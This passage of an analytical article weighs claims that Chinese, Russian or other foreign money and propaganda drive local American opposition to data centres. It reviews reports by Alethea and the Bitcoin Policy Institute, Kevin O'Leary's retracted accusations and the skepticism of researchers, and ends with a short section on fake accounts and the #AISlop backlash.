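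The American company Alethea sells services that detect such campaigns. Its *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) reports roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June, or about four a day across all three countries. Most appeared in openly published articles and broadcasts, so the count is weak evidence about fake accounts. Some were not aimed at Americans, including Chinese articles telling domestic readers how well China's data centres were doing.

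Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, objects that nearly all of Alethea's examples repeat the work of American journalists and researchers. Pro-Russian accounts, for instance, reposted thermal images of data centres that the American broadcaster PBS had aired first. Alethea agrees that foreign actors often don't need to invent anything. A government can use true stories as propaganda by choosing which ones to repeat, but Americans could already read these stories at home, so it is hard to attribute the anger they caused to a foreign broadcaster.

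Alethea found that Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, published two false stories about a data centre in Armenia. One was an earthquake warning on a site imitating the technology news site TechCrunch, and the other appeared on an imitation of Gizmodo. Because both stories were about Armenia, they are poor evidence about protests in Utah or Ohio.

Alethea describes state media, covert operations and AI slop as three "layers" on top of genuine local opposition, and places the Bangladeshi Facebook pages in the slop layer. Grouping them this way makes the pages look like part of a foreign campaign, although Alethea doesn't show that any state pays or directs them. On its website, Alethea warns that such activity, if unchecked, could lead to "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition", and invites worried companies to get in touch. When Richards asked about the effect so far, Alethea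 replied that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

### The claim that foreign money pays for the opposition

Some supporters of data centres go further and claim that foreign money is paying for the opposition. Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, told an industry event in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money", according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). President Trump said that "a big part of it is China". Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind the Stratos project in Utah, called Chinese funding of his opponents "an irrefutable fact".

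O'Leary said his team had used IP addresses to trace misinformation to two "cells" in Utah: the Alliance for a Better Utah and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates. Outsiders can't normally see social media users' IP addresses, so it is unclear how his team could have done this. Even a successful trace would show only that two Utah organisations had posted about a project in Utah. Michigan Public reported that the Alliance's revenue had stayed near $200,000 a year for a decade, which doesn't fit a claim that China had sent it millions.

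On 25 June O'Leary posted that he had "no evidence" that China funded either organisation or the three people he had named. Fox Business apologised the next day (Media Matters, *Fox Business anchor Maria Bartiromo apologizes for guest Kevin O'Leary accusing opponents*, 2026). In July the two organisations and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation. Their lawyers said O'Leary had backed down only after receiving a legal demand (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Kevin O'Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money*, 2026). O'Leary's lawyer called the lawsuit a "cash grab".

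The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a non-profit that promotes cryptocurrency, made a more detailed case in a report that O'Leary and Republican politicians have used. Published on 18 May, it describes three channels of foreign influence:

- Chinese state media, which run stories about the harm done by American data centres.
- A network of American left-wing groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American Marxist millionaire who lives in Shanghai.
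- Foreign billionaires and their foundations, which have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups.

The most thorough reply is *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* by Andy Masley, a blogger who thinks much of the panic about data centres is mistaken and so has little reason to protect the people who oppose them. He traces the $2 billion to donors in Europe, or with European ties, who gave it mostly over ten-year periods to hundreds of organisations working on subjects such as climate and health. Some of these organisations later opposed data centres, but nobody knows how much of the money paid for that opposition. Senator Tom Cotton still quoted the figure in a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate a foreign network "led by the Chinese Communist Party".

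A smaller figure from the American Energy Institute has the same problem. The institute reported in April that 12 organisations opposing data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. According to Masley, the money came from Europe and funded all of the organisations' work, not just their opposition to data centres, and much of it arrived before the data centre boom.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute also saw a sign of coordination in how quickly Senator Bernie Sanders acted. More than 230 groups signed a letter demanding a national moratorium in December 2025, and Sanders introduced a bill 107 days later. But the groups had coordinated openly, signing the letter under their own names. Masley checked the signatories and found that two had loose ties to Singham's network.

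The institute's second report, published in June, has better evidence. It describes 21 local campaigns in 14 states that involved the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which shares many leaders with Singham's organisations. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the party trained residents to knock on doors and ran a petition that gathered 20,000 signatures. The county executive then paused permits for data centres, a decision the party very probably influenced.

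However, the report doesn't show that Singham funds the party, which has existed since 2004. In DeForest, Wisconsin, an ordinary residents' group led the campaign and the party only helped. Even in Maryland, the party needed thousands of people willing to sign. In the same report, the institute calls the opposition "real and mostly homegrown".

Industry groups have tried to prove foreign involvement by listing hostile posts from abroad, but they admitted to Axios that they couldn't say how many came from China or its proxies. One of their examples is an account in Africa that complained about a Meta data centre in Georgia. Axios notes that the complaint was based on reporting like that in the *New York Times*. The account's location doesn't show whether its owner posted for money, out of conviction or on a government's orders.

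Researchers who study influence operations are mostly unconvinced. "We haven't found much," Linvill told Michigan Public. He couldn't rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, but he saw no need for it to when real people were already making the argument. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, told WIRED that English-language Chinese media normally pick up stories from American media. Kyle Chan of Brookings wanted more evidence before estimating any effect, though he thought the attempts were worth tracking.

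Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest". That is too sweeping, since Graphika and Alethea are not large technology companies, though they also have commercial interests. Linvill's check of X's claim is valuable partly because he works for a university.

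The dates also count against the theory. All the posts that Linvill found are from January 2026, when hundreds of local groups already existed, so they can't have started those groups, though they might have increased support for them. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% of Americans in February and March to 61% in August, according to University of Pennsylvania surveys reported by Axios. But almost nobody saw the posts, so they are very unlikely to have caused that rise.

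### Fake accounts and #AISlop

None of these investigations reports fake accounts using #AISlop. The hashtags OpenAI lists are #capacityauction, #datacentersuccess and #datacenters. The closest thing to an online attack on AI products is the false story about stolen ChatGPT data, which concerned privacy rather than bad content and didn't spread beyond X.

Some accounts using #AISlop could still be fake, because the investigators looked mainly at data centres, elections and world affairs, and would probably have missed an account posing as an illustrator to complain about cat videos. But a government that wanted to slow American AI would gain much more from blocking a data centre than from embarrassing a soft-drink company.

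Content farms have a better reason to exploit the #AISlop backlash, because their pictures of mown fields already draw comments from people who hate slop. Some commenters thank the imaginary farmer for standing firm, while others are angry that somebody used a data centre to make the picture.
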